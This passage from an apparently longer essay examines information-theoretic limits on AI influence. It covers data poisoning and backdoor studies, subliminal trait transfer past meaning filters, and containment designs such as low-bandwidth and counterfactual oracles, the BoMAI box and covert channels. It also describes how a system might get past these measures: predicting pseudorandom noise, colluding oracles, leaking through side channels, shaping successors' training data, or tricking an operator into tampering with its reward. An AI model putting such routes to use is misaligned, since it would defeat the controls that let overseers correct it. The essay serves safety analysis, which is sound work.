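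A model that does not reason about its successors can still influence them through the data it leaves behind. A model that does could influence them more deliberately, especially if it had information about how developers select their training data. If it had learned which outputs pass the developers' filters, it would be in much the same position as the system that had observed the password.

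## How a small message produces a large effect

The 50-bit password could release a million-bit message only because someone had built a lock that responded to it. The lock is an amplifier, a part of the world that turns a small input into a large effect. Other amplifiers let a signature close a factory or one word in an email start a year of work. Amplifiers seem to contradict the data processing inequality because the effect is so much larger than the message.

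The inequality limits how much an effect can depend on which message came in, but not how large the effect can be. If an amplifier multiplies a voltage by exactly a million, every input has its own output. The actual and reference distributions keep the same probabilities but attach them to larger voltages, so the KL divergence between them doesn't change. A real amplifier also magnifies any noise in its input and adds some of its own, so its output preserves less of the divergence.

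If a button demolishes a tower block, a system that always presses it has one bit of influence at the button and one bit at the tower, measured against a coin toss that decides whether to press. Thousands of tons of concrete fall, but the system has only chosen between two outcomes that other people had prepared.

### Switches and dials

Philosophers of biology have a similar problem when they ask whether DNA is a different kind of cause from the other molecules in a cell. *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for* (Ferreira Ruiz, 2021) discusses James Woodward's comparison between a radio's on/off switch and its tuning dial. The switch determines whether anything plays, but only the dial gives fine control over what plays.

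Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed measuring this kind of control by the mutual information between the settings someone imposes on a cause and the effects that follow. A two-position switch has at most one bit of control. A radio dial with 20 positions, each for a different station, has log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits if every position is equally likely.

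Ferreira Ruiz also imagines a 20-position dial on which twelve positions play the same Genesis programme, three play the same country music and the other five each play something different. With all positions equally likely, this dial scores 1.93 bits, slightly less than the 2 bits for a dial with four positions and four stations. If a driver instead chose the seven programmes equally often, the score would be log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits. The score therefore has no definite value until someone assigns probabilities to the settings, as Griffiths and colleagues point out.

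Ferreira Ruiz objects that the measure mixes how many settings and results there are with how closely they correspond, which are separate features. An ordinary switch, a dial with four settings that lead to only two results, and a switch with four possible results, two of them equally likely in each position, all score one bit.

Like the other measures in bits, this one does not account for the stakes, so a switch that opens a dam's floodgates gets the same score as the switch on the radio.

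### Levers that someone has already built

Suppose the tower needs 200 explosive charges, each of which could go in any of 1,024 places, and only one arrangement brings it straight down. Specifying that arrangement takes 200 × 10 = 2,000 bits. An AI system that had to choose the places itself would need to send all 2,000 bits to the people drilling the holes. Once the charges are in place, it needs to send only one bit to detonate them, because the engineers have already done nearly all of the selection.

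Small signals can also have large effects in evolved organisms. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) discusses cases in which the presence of a particular protein triggers the formation of an entire body part. Biologists say that such a protein merely "permits" the process, because the details of the body part come from elsewhere.

The 2ⁿ bound still holds for levers. A system with one bit of output can make the tower's collapse at most twice as likely as random output would. But with the charges in place, pressing the button at random brings the tower down half the time, so the bound offers no protection. Before the engineers started work, a random arrangement would have succeeded with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, so the same bound would have made a one-bit system practically harmless.

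A number of bits that is safe to send to one place may be far too many for another. Ten bits sent to a printer don't do much, but they are enough to pick any button in a control room with a thousand of them.

What people connect to an AI system's output can also change while the system stays the same. Suppose the company replaces its analyst and manager with a script that buys any supplier the AI system calls sound. The system's answer still has one bit, but it now determines the purchase without the earlier noise. If the script later handles contracts a hundred times larger, the stakes rise again with no change in any information measure. Anyone relying on a limit in bits would have to keep checking what the output is connected to.

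### Messages that copy themselves

A chain letter needs no prepared mechanism, only people willing to forward it. Its reach depends mainly on R, the average number of new people each recipient sends it to. Starting from one recipient, the expected number of new recipients in round g is Rᵍ. By round 20, that is more than a million if R = 2 and about one millionth if R = 0.5.

The standard mathematics of branching processes, which also describes the early stages of epidemics, gives the following figures for a message that starts with one person. They assume that recipients forward it independently and at random (a Poisson distribution) and that new people never run out:

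| Average copies per recipient (R) | Expected total number of recipients | Chance of spreading without end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0% |
| 1.1 | No limit | 18% |
| 1.5 | No limit | 58% |
| 2 | No limit | 80% |

In practice the spread slows down as more people have already seen the message, which brings R below 1.

A million identical copies of a 100-bit message carry only 100 bits about what the sender chose. The recipients supply the paper, storage and attention that the extra copies need. But a few bits of choice can have a large effect on R, the average number of new people each recipient passes the message to. Picking the most contagious of 1,024 drafts takes ten bits. If this raises R from 0.9 to 1.1, a message that would have reached about ten people on average has an 18 percent chance of reaching almost any number.

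However, reach differs from influence. In the trees of copies, a verdict could reach a million people and still give them almost no information about the original.

The threshold is stricter for exact copies. If a fraction ε of copies contain a change, the number of exact copies grows only if R(1 − ε) is more than 1. With R = 1.1 and ε = 0.1, the product is 0.99, so the original wording dies out even though altered versions may continue to spread. Digital copying makes ε negligible, so R is the number to control. Requiring people to approve every forwarded message might reduce R substantially, but limiting the length of messages would have little effect on it.

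### Starting another optimizer

In a more extreme case, a few lines of code could start a superintelligence on a remote server. Wentworth agreed with the reader who raised this case that sending the code takes little optimization, but replied that the sender couldn't choose the new system's goal without sending more bits. Suppose the starting code takes 1,000 bits and the new system could have any of about a million goals. Picking a particular goal takes another 20 bits, so a sender limited to 1,000 bits can start the system but can't choose its goal.

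This reply is right about control. Whether it reassures someone who fears any such outcome depends on what proportion of the goals are harmful, which we can't determine from information theory. If only one goal in a million is harmless, starting a harmless superintelligence takes 1,020 bits, while starting a harmful one takes practically no more than 1,000, since almost any random goal will do. An output limit between those two figures would prevent someone from starting a harmless superintelligence but still allow them to start a harmful one. If only one goal in a million is harmful, the extra 20 bits are an obstacle to starting a harmful one.

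The reply is more useful against a system trying to pass its own goal to a successor, because such a system would gain little by starting an optimizer with a random goal. But specifying the goal may take few extra bits, since a goal can refer to something that already exists. If the server holds 1,024 documents, specifying which one the new system should follow takes ten bits, however long the document is.

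A short message can also recruit people and companies as optimizers. A purchasing department might spend months on a one-line request to find a cheaper supplier. If influence is measured against a random request, the department would have worked just as hard on something else, so the measured influence never exceeds the bits in the request. The department provides all the skill, but this makes no difference to the supplier that loses the contract.

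### Chaos magnifies without steering

The atmosphere can amplify a butterfly's wing-flap without giving anyone control over the hurricane. The doubling map, a very simple chaotic system, shows why:

x → 2x mod 1

Here x is a number between 0 and 1, and each step doubles it and drops the whole-number part. In binary, x is written 0.b₁b₂b₃…. Doubling moves the point one place to the right, and dropping the whole-number part deletes the first digit, so after n steps x is 0.bₙ₊₁bₙ₊₂….

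A change of 2⁻³⁰, which is less than a billionth, affects the 30th binary digit. After 29 steps this digit has moved to the front, and the change has grown to one half. In general, a change of 2⁻ᵏ becomes large after about k steps.

Suppose an AI system can either add 2⁻³⁰ to x or leave it alone, and its goal is for x to be in the upper half of the range after 29 steps. Adding 2⁻³⁰ flips the 30th digit, so the system should do it only if that digit is 0. If the system has only the first 29 digits and the 30th is equally likely to be 0 or 1, x has an even chance of ending up in the upper half whether or not the system adds 2⁻³⁰. The nudge makes a large difference to where x ends up, yet the total variation between the distributions of x with and without the nudge is zero.

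If the system knows one more digit, it can choose which half x lands in every time. A narrower target requires more digits. To put x in a chosen interval of width 1/1,024 after 29 steps, the system must know 39 digits and be able to adjust the last ten. Acting earlier lets it use a smaller nudge, but for each extra step it must know the state twice as precisely.

Steering requires such precise knowledge only when it relies on a single early nudge. According to the data-rate theorem, a system that can observe and correct x at every step needs little more than one bit of information per step.

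The doubling map also erases large differences. A system that could set only the first ten binary digits of x would have no influence after ten steps, because the map would have deleted all ten.

Someone trying to prevent a disaster has less to fear from chaos than from a lever. If a tenth of the range of outcomes is disastrous, a blind nudge to a chaotic system leaves the probability of disaster at one in ten, whereas a lever lets its user raise that probability to one. The difference depends partly on what the user knows. An AI system that could predict a chaotic market in enough detail would find many small trades that worked like levers, but without that knowledge its trades would only disturb the market at random.

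### Small shares of the training data

A small amount of text in a language model's training data can cause a lasting change in the model's behaviour. Data poisoning means deliberately planting text in the training data to cause such a change. The aim is often to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a later message to the model contains a particular trigger.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the usual assumption that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also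 trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. For each combination of model size and amount of text, they used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran each setup three times, which made 72 models in all.

The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. A hundred documents didn't reliably create the backdoor in any model, but 250 worked at every size. Those 250 documents were 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. A rule that limited each source to 0.001 percent of the data would have stopped them in the smallest model but not in the largest, although they worked in both.

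This is consistent with the bounds on influence. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, so even at one bit per token, the 2ⁿ bound would allow them to make an event 2⁴²⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. The bound for repeated use likewise depends on the number of documents, not their share of the total.

The poisoned documents' share of the corpus probably matters so little partly because those documents contain nearly all the evidence the model sees about what follows the trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text in their training data.

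Fine-tuning existing models, which means training them further on a smaller dataset, produced a similar pattern. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 affected a backdoor's success much less than changing the number of poisoned examples did. In another experiment, however, further training on clean data alone gradually weakened a backdoor.

Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours, and that getting chosen documents into a developer's dataset may be harder than writing enough of them. The study also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

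Later work gives mixed results on whether planted behaviour survives further training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a harmful behaviour planted in the original training data could survive clean post-training, and succeeded more often in larger models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend for a planted preference between two named entities. After instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the original effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 percent. The results may differ because a preference can show up in ordinary answers, where later training can change it, while a backdoor stays hidden unless its trigger appears.

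Unlike the success of a narrow backdoor, the damage to a model's general quality grows with the share of poisoned data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted larger fractions of the training data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage was roughly proportional to εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share. A simple theory in which everything varies smoothly gives a = 2, so doubling the share would quadruple the damage. The measured exponent wasn't a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length.

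### When clean data strengthens the effect

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. They told Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. The original model never answered in German after being fine-tuned on these lists alone. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in German for 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

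Extra training time doesn't explain the result, since training on the poisoned lists alone for just as many steps still produced no German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced an effect of at most 4 percent. When Clarke and colleagues kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the share that was poisoned, the effect peaked at 59 percent when 30 percent of the lists were poisoned and disappeared when all were.

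The same effect appeared with other kinds of data. A model trained on 600 outdated bird names for a user named Michael rarely adopted a 19th-century style, but adding 20,000 modern bird names for other users raised the rate to 72 percent when the prompt mentioned Michael. In an experiment with examples of cheating on tasks, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7 to 15.7 percent under the system prompt that had accompanied the cheating examples. Under an ordinary prompt, the rate stayed near 4 percent.

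Their explanation is that the poisoned lists leave it unclear what the German goes with. The name Michael and the number task always occur together, and the training method favours linking German to the task, so nothing shows up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without any link to German, which leaves the name as the explanation. A simple regression model gives the fraction of the trait that appears when someone mentions the name:

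L = 1 / (1 + c/m + c/(a + qn))

Here m is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and about 0.76 when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added.

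As n grows without limit, L approaches 1/(1 + c/m), which depends on the number of poisoned examples but not on their share. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern, although their models learned from much more varied text. The formula can't explain why Gemma-3-4b-it, another small model, learned the German habit from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data, or why extremely heavy dilution weakened the effect again. Apart from a small image classifier, all the models tested were fine-tuned and had 4 or 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the effect occurs in larger models or during pretraining.

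The result also makes it harder to give a document its own contraction coefficient. The channel from the document to the model's behaviour includes the rest of the training data, and changing that data can turn a coefficient near zero into a large one. Similarly, the analysts' notes on the verdict and the coin toss were informative only together.

A developer who tested only the 5,000 poisoned lists would have found no German and might have approved them. To measure the lists' influence, the developer would have to train the model on the full dataset with and without them, then test both versions on prompts that mention Michael. Nobody would think to use those prompts without already suspecting the name.

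## When the bounds support containment

An AI system in a sealed room with a single cable for its answers is a simpler case than a model trained on millions of documents, since nobody can list every way those documents might affect the model. If nothing else leaves the room and the answers are short, the 2ⁿ bound limits the system's effect on every event outside. If noise garbles the answers on the way, Dobrushin's coefficient limits the effect further. Both limits hold regardless of the system's goals or intelligence.

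This argument for containment has five premises. First, the operators have identified every path by which the system can affect the outside. Second, the noise on those paths is independent of the system, and the system can't predict it. Third, the system can use those paths only a limited number of times. Fourth, nothing outside restores a signal that the argument treats as lost, or gives a harmless message dangerous effects. Fifth, the limit applies to single events, not only to averages.

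### One answer of 20 bits

Suppose the system may give one 20-bit answer (four characters from a 32-symbol alphabet), and a random answer would lead to some disaster with probability 10⁻¹². The choice of answer can multiply this probability by at most 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million, so the disaster's probability is at most about 10⁻⁶.

A second answer of the same length makes the bound useless, because 40 bits allow a factor of about 1.1 × 10¹², which raises the ceiling above 1. After 100 answers, each chosen in response to what followed the earlier ones, the total is 2,000 bits and the factor is about 10⁶⁰². Yes-or-no answers add at most one bit each, but operators who wanted to keep the ceiling below one in a thousand could ask for only 29 of them in total.

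The operators might treat each answer separately. Suppose a random answer in any given week would cause a disaster that week with probability 10⁻¹², whatever the system had written in earlier weeks. Each week's risk is then at most about 10⁻⁶, and the total over 100 weeks is at most about 10⁻⁴. But this assumes that earlier answers can't raise the 10⁻¹² probability, which is a strong assumption. If an early answer persuades someone to connect the system's output to a control room, a random answer in a later week becomes far more dangerous.

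It is also unclear how anyone could know that the reference probability is 10⁻¹². To rule out a higher rate with 95 percent confidence, the operators would have to observe about three trillion random answers without a disaster.

The estimate also assumes much of what it is meant to prove. If one of the roughly one million possible answers were certain to cause the disaster, a random answer would cause it about once in a million tries, so the reference probability would be at least about 10⁻⁶. Anyone who puts it at 10⁻¹² has already assumed that none of the million answers is very dangerous. A person could check this assumption for 16 answers by thinking about each one, but that is hardly practical for a million, and the bound doesn't make it any easier.

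### Noise, time and averages

The operators could add noise instead of shortening the answers. If a device reverses each yes-or-no answer with probability 0.49, Dobrushin's coefficient is only 0.02, and the capacity is about 0.0003 bits per answer. But if the device uses a pseudorandom number generator and the system has worked out its starting value, the system can reverse the affected answers in advance so that every answer arrives as intended.

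Even unpredictable noise gives little protection against a fast channel. At 1,000 uses per second, the same channel can carry about 1,000 bits an hour.

Some designs limit the total information a system can pass on, even if it runs for years. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) studies deterministic systems with finitely many internal states. The information that one user of such a system can pass to another grows either in proportion to time or only with its logarithm, and Mestel gives an efficient method for telling which. For example, a program that can ring a bell only once, at any second, has about a million options over a million seconds, which is about 20 bits. Running it for ten years would add only about eight more. A program that can ring the bell or stay silent every second could pass on a million bits in a million seconds. Mestel left systems with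 random behaviour as an open problem.

Mestel also uses an example from Smith to show why average information is a poor measure of security. A program reveals an entire secret one time in eight and nothing the rest of the time. If the secret is a 128-bit key, the average leak is 16 bits, the same as for a program that always reveals 16 particular bits of the key. An attacker gets the whole key from the first program with probability 1/8, but can guess it from the second program's output with probability only 2⁻¹¹². Maximal leakage is about 125 bits for the first program and 16 bits for the second. A containment argument needs a measure like this because the system may need to succeed only once.

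People outside the room may repair the AI's message by writing it down or comparing notes. If the operators calculate the limit at the exit from the room, this repair can't raise it, because by the data processing inequality nothing that happens to the message afterwards can. Repair does threaten an argument that relies on people outside forgetting or garbling the message. An amplifier doesn't add bits either, but building a new one can greatly increase the reference probability of a disaster even if nothing about the room changes.

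### Oracles with a short list of answers

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed two designs meant to be safe even if the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, would get the highest possible reward by escaping, and could write at least one thing that would eventually lead someone to release it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of permitted answers, such as yes and no. If the operators have correctly judged every answer on the list to be safe, the oracle's motives don't matter. The safety comes from this checking, which is possible because the list is short. They also suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. This permits more general answers, but the estimate is about as hard to justify as the figure of 10⁻¹².

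The design needs an oracle that optimizes only for the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together. Using several oracles raises the same problem. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to 5 bits but need a 10-bit answer, so they ask one oracle for each half. Each oracle chooses from 32 safe messages, but together they choose from 1,024 combinations that nobody has checked. If the operators can verify the first half and settle the first oracle's reward before starting the second, the oracles have no opportunity to collude. If the operators can verify only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

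The main drawback is that people have to write the list, so an oracle that picks from 1,024 research projects can't propose a new one. A good choice among existing projects could still be valuable, and the operators don't need to know in advance what makes a project good. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice alongside a randomly chosen project, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out than the random one.

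Some questions are unsuitable even with a short list of possible answers. If investors rush to buy whichever share the oracle names as next week's best performer, the oracle's answer makes that share the best performer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle stayed silent. For a question about shares, every share on the list would have to be safe to promote.

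### Oracles rewarded only when nobody reads the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, can write as much as it likes. With some small probability, an "erasure" occurs. A machine hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens and scores the answer for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with no reward before anyone reads what it wrote. Its reward is

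R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's prediction and S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)². The average of this score is highest when o equals the expected value of F. The oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody ever sees the prediction, and it gains nothing from an answer that persuades its readers to release it.

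In one experiment, a small neural network learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company that would earn x if nobody saw the prediction earns 0.7x + 0.6p if the network publicly predicts p. The network learned only from predictions that were erased before anyone saw them, and its error on those fell to zero. For a company with x = 6 it would predict 6, and publishing this would raise the actual profit to 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public predictions could do better by predicting 10.5, because publishing that prediction would raise the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

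The answer can be as long as a book, so a limit on the number of bits offers almost no protection here. The design relies on the oracle's incentives, so it fails if training has given the oracle a goal other than this reward, or if the oracle can manipulate the scoring machine. A low-bandwidth oracle with a correctly checked list would still be safe in both cases, at least for a single answer.

The counterfactual oracle limits usefulness in a different way. A machine has to be able to score every answer, so asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone actually tries the treatment after an erasure. If erasures happen one time in a hundred, the operators lose about one answer in a hundred. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second one's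 answer.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the oracle uses for planning, so nobody has to hide real answers. It also notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can prevent from coming true. A counterfactual oracle suits this purpose because it describes what would happen without the warning.

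### A boxed agent with a locked door

Some tasks need a conversation. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, which shares a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent gets zero reward for any remaining steps. The agent maximizes its reward for the current episode only. That reward is final before the operator can act outside the room, so gaining power there wouldn't help the agent.

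Cohen and colleagues designed a building to keep information from leaving the room during an episode. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes and types by blocking laser beams. Near-vacuums separate the layers, and a metal cage around the outside blocks radio signals. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the computer's memory is erased and the whole structure explodes.

The glass box needs a solid support, which could carry vibrations. One section of the support would damp them, and another would add enough random noise to keep the information that gets out below a chosen number of bits per episode. The designers choose this noise, so they can make it independent of the agent, which is hard to guarantee for noise from human memory. They also try to list the paths information could take from physics, assuming that it can cross space only through matter waves, packets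 of matter, light and gravitational waves. The list includes the neutrinos that the operator's body blocks, about one every few years.

This limit applies only while the door is closed. Afterwards, the operator leaves having read everything the agent wrote. The box protects the outside world only indirectly, by keeping the agent uninterested in it.

Cohen and colleagues address a gap in the incentive argument. The agent might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer has stored, which someone could raise after the episode. The agent would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that tampers with the memory. To prevent this, they penalize theories of the world that need a lot of memory to predict events during an episode. They assume that a theory in which outside events affect the rewards needs more memory than one that covers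 only the room. Given this assumption, the probability that the agent eventually stops using the dangerous theories approaches 1 as the penalty increases.

That guarantee doesn't bound how long "eventually" takes. For the early period, Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that the agent would soon learn that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. The algorithm also needs far too much computation to run, because it has to consider an enormous class of theories about the world, such as every computable one.

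In return, the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who demonstrates the tasks, and its answers can be much longer than a low-bandwidth oracle's. The operator has to judge each answer without leaving the room or consulting anyone outside it, so the agent is rewarded for convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because people can find the mistake later and return with better questions, such as a request for the best argument against the agent's own proposal.

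### A boundary as a limit on information flow

The premise that operators have counted every path can be stated mathematically. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch defines a living system's boundary by the information that crosses it, and lists AI boxing among the problems that such a definition might help with.

Critch divides the world at each moment into four parts. V is the system's interior, A the part of the boundary through which it acts, P the part through which it perceives, and E everything else. Exfiltration is the information that gets out of the interior without going through A. With primes marking the next moment, it is

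I(V; P′, E′ | A, P, E)

combined over time. This is zero if someone who already knows the system's outputs and surroundings could learn nothing more about what happens next outside by looking at the interior. Infiltration is the corresponding measure for information that gets in without going through P.

For an AI system, V could be the weights and internal calculations, and A the official output. If the speed of the cooling fans reveals one bit per second about the calculations beyond what the output reveals, the exfiltration is one bit per second. Zero exfiltration would mean that the operators hadn't missed any path. It wouldn't limit what the system sends through A, so the system could still publish many persuasive books. A containment argument therefore needs a separate limit on A, which may make the system less useful.

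Critch leaves open whether to combine the moments by an average or a maximum. The choice matters a great deal for containment, because a million bits leaked in one second of a million-second run average only one bit per second. Even the maximum isn't fully reliable, because mutual information at a single moment is an average over everything that might happen then.

One critic objected that the measure depends on which histories of the world are likely, whereas we expect a real boundary to hold up under unusual events, such as a bullet hitting it. A room that leaks only when someone drills into the wall would have almost no exfiltration if drilling is rare, but a system that could persuade someone to drill would make drilling more likely. Nobody could calculate the measure exactly either, because V and E are supposed to include every detail of the world. A test could find a leak, but it couldn't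 rule one out.

### Paths that nobody meant to build

Computer scientists faced this problem long before anyone tried to contain an AI system. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asks how a customer can run someone else's program on private data without the data reaching the program's owner. Blocking messages and shared files isn't enough, because the program could hide a few bits, or a few tens of bits, in the bill it sends the customer, and the program's owner gets a copy.

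Another of Lampson's leaks uses a safety feature of some operating systems, which stops one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. The confined program opens a file for reading to send a 1 and leaves it closed to send a 0, and an accomplice learns the bit by trying to write to the file. With two more files as clocks, the confined program can send a steady stream of bits without writing anything.

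The program can also vary how hard it makes the computer work, while an accomplice on the same machine watches for slowdowns. Lampson called paths like this covert channels, because nobody intended them to carry information. Other users' activity makes the channel noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can send a message reliably as long as the program has any effect on the machine's speed. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* likewise treats error-correcting codes as a normal part of using such a channel. Noise lowers the rate, so it protects a secret only while the program has too little time to send it.

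Lampson's simplest remedy is to forbid the program from calling any other program, including the operating system, but this is too restrictive to be practical. The alternative is to find and block every channel. Lampson doubted that this could be done rigorously for even a moderately complex system, and his six examples covered only the possibilities he could think of. He also proposed masking a program's effect on the computer by slowing it down or adding unnecessary disk activity. Where this cost too much, the customer could settle for limiting the covert channels' capacity.

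Limiting the capacity of covert channels became a standard approach. In a 1975 response to Lampson, summarized in lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner thought that closing the channels would slow computers down unreasonably. Each program would need a private clock that depended only on its own activity, and even that might fail because users can tell the time without the computer. According to the National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), the US Department of Defense later required the makers of its most secure computers to identify covert channels and find the highest rate at which each could carry information.

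The department's criteria treated more than 100 bits per second as high and less than one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. The lower threshold may be reasonable for large collections of secret documents, which would take a very long time to leak at that rate, but it is lenient for an AI system. At one bit per second, the 50-bit password that unlocked a million bits takes less than a minute to send, and the bound on a disaster with reference probability 10⁻¹² becomes useless after 40 seconds.

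The guide also leaves out channels that only administrators can use, because administrators have to be trusted anyway and could disclose secrets more easily by other means. But even entirely trustworthy operators may be an AI system's best channel to the outside, because they read what it writes.

### What passes through a filter on meaning

With language models, people often try to close a path by removing any text whose meaning looks suspicious. Subliminal learning shows how much such a filter can miss. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. The experimenters tell a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators. They fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without showing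 it the instruction, and ask it for its favourite animal. The student sometimes names cats.

The filter removed every mention of cats but did not restrict which numbers the teacher produced. A three-digit number can carry about 10 bits, so 10,000 lists of ten such numbers can carry about a million bits, far more than is needed to specify a favourite animal. The teacher apparently did not encode anything deliberately, and a system that did could use the same capacity much more effectively.

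Subliminal learning has clear limits. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found it when teacher and student shared a base model, and later work traced it mostly to the few places where teachers with different traits would choose different numbers. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a method that adds a small set of trainable parameters to a frozen model. With one size of addition, a model trained on lists from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers, up from 9 percent before training. The figure fell to 13 percent when they removed the system prompt that accompanied the training lists. It was about 10 percent when they made the addition 16 times larger, and the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a stable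 channel.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, also found that students acquired some of their teachers' traits. Their test may have been more sensitive, since they compared the probabilities the student assigned to two animals' names instead of counting how often it named one. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed seven traits through successive generations of models and found that they usually decayed or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the models' writing got worse. These results suggest that the channel is weak and unreliable in ordinary use, but a careful count of paths would still have to include it.

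Kim and Choi also tried to close the channel by repeatedly banning the character that the teacher's lists overused most compared with a neutral model's. For example, a model told to love slugs wrote 8 as the second digit slightly too often. When they banned that, it overused 3 as the third digit, and after that 8 as the third digit. Across two models, 16 traits and six formats, a new excess appeared after the first ban in 102 of 192 combinations, but in none of 24 runs with neutral prompts.

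In another test, Kim and Choi banned all digits. A model told to love snails then wrote "snail" in about 2 percent of the list items. When they banned the name, it wrote fragments such as "snai", and when they banned the first three letters, it wrote made-up words such as "snill" and "snoo". The share of items with these traces didn't shrink. They compare this to squeezing a balloon, which bulges somewhere else. Teachers that had learned their preference through fine-tuning didn't show the digit-by-digit pattern.

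The widest ban cut the trait passed to students to about a quarter of its original strength, although the lists from two different teachers remained 81 percent as distinguishable as before. Kim and Choi also found a small circuit in the teacher that wrote the trait into its output, and altering it halved the transfer. Neither method stopped the transfer completely, and altering the circuit requires access to the teacher's internals.

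A student can even pick up a trait without seeing any of the teacher's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), students wrote invented syllables or numbers in groups of eight attempts, and the teacher, a judge model with a favourite animal, gave each attempt a single score. The students trained only on their own outputs and these scores. In 17 of 48 settings, the student's preference shifted measurably towards the judge's animal. The shift disappeared when Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges with different favourites.

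Scores can carry more information than they seem to, because ranking eight attempts can convey log₂ 8! ≈ 15 bits and training repeats this many times. Kim and Choi found only small shifts in the students, however. The relative likelihood of two animals' names changed by roughly 7 percent, and in several settings the animal that the student named hardly changed. They detected no transfer from judges in a different model family. But when they used judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive writing, some of these tendencies did reach the students' answers.

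To limit the teacher's influence without having to recognize the trait, a developer would have to restrict how many choices the teacher makes, for example by using fewer lists or replacing its numbers with random ones. Random numbers would remove the influence entirely, but then there would be no reason to use a teacher.

Operators can also miss an ordinary path. A configuration mistake might connect a supposedly isolated test environment to the internet, and a limit calculated for the intended output would then no longer apply.

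## When the bounds support a limit on impact

An AI system that runs a warehouse or repairs software can't do its work if it is isolated from the outside world. Its operators might instead let it act but design it to change as little as possible beyond its task.

Penalizing every difference the system makes would not limit its impact, because almost any action disturbs countless molecules. A robot that carries a box across a room would get about the same penalty whether or not it knocked over a vase, so it would have no reason to avoid the vase.

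### Comparing the world with and without the system

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose giving an AI the utility function

U = u − μR

where u scores the task, R measures impact and μ sets how much impact counts. The task score has a maximum and the impact penalty doesn't, so no success at the task can outweigh a large enough impact.

Armstrong and Levinstein's reference is a world in which the AI never turned on. The start signal travels through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing, which gives this world a nonzero probability for the AI to reason with. R compares the likelihood of later events if the signal arrives with their likelihood if it fails. Armstrong and Levinstein would also put the AI in a box, but only to stop people from reacting to the mere fact that it is running.

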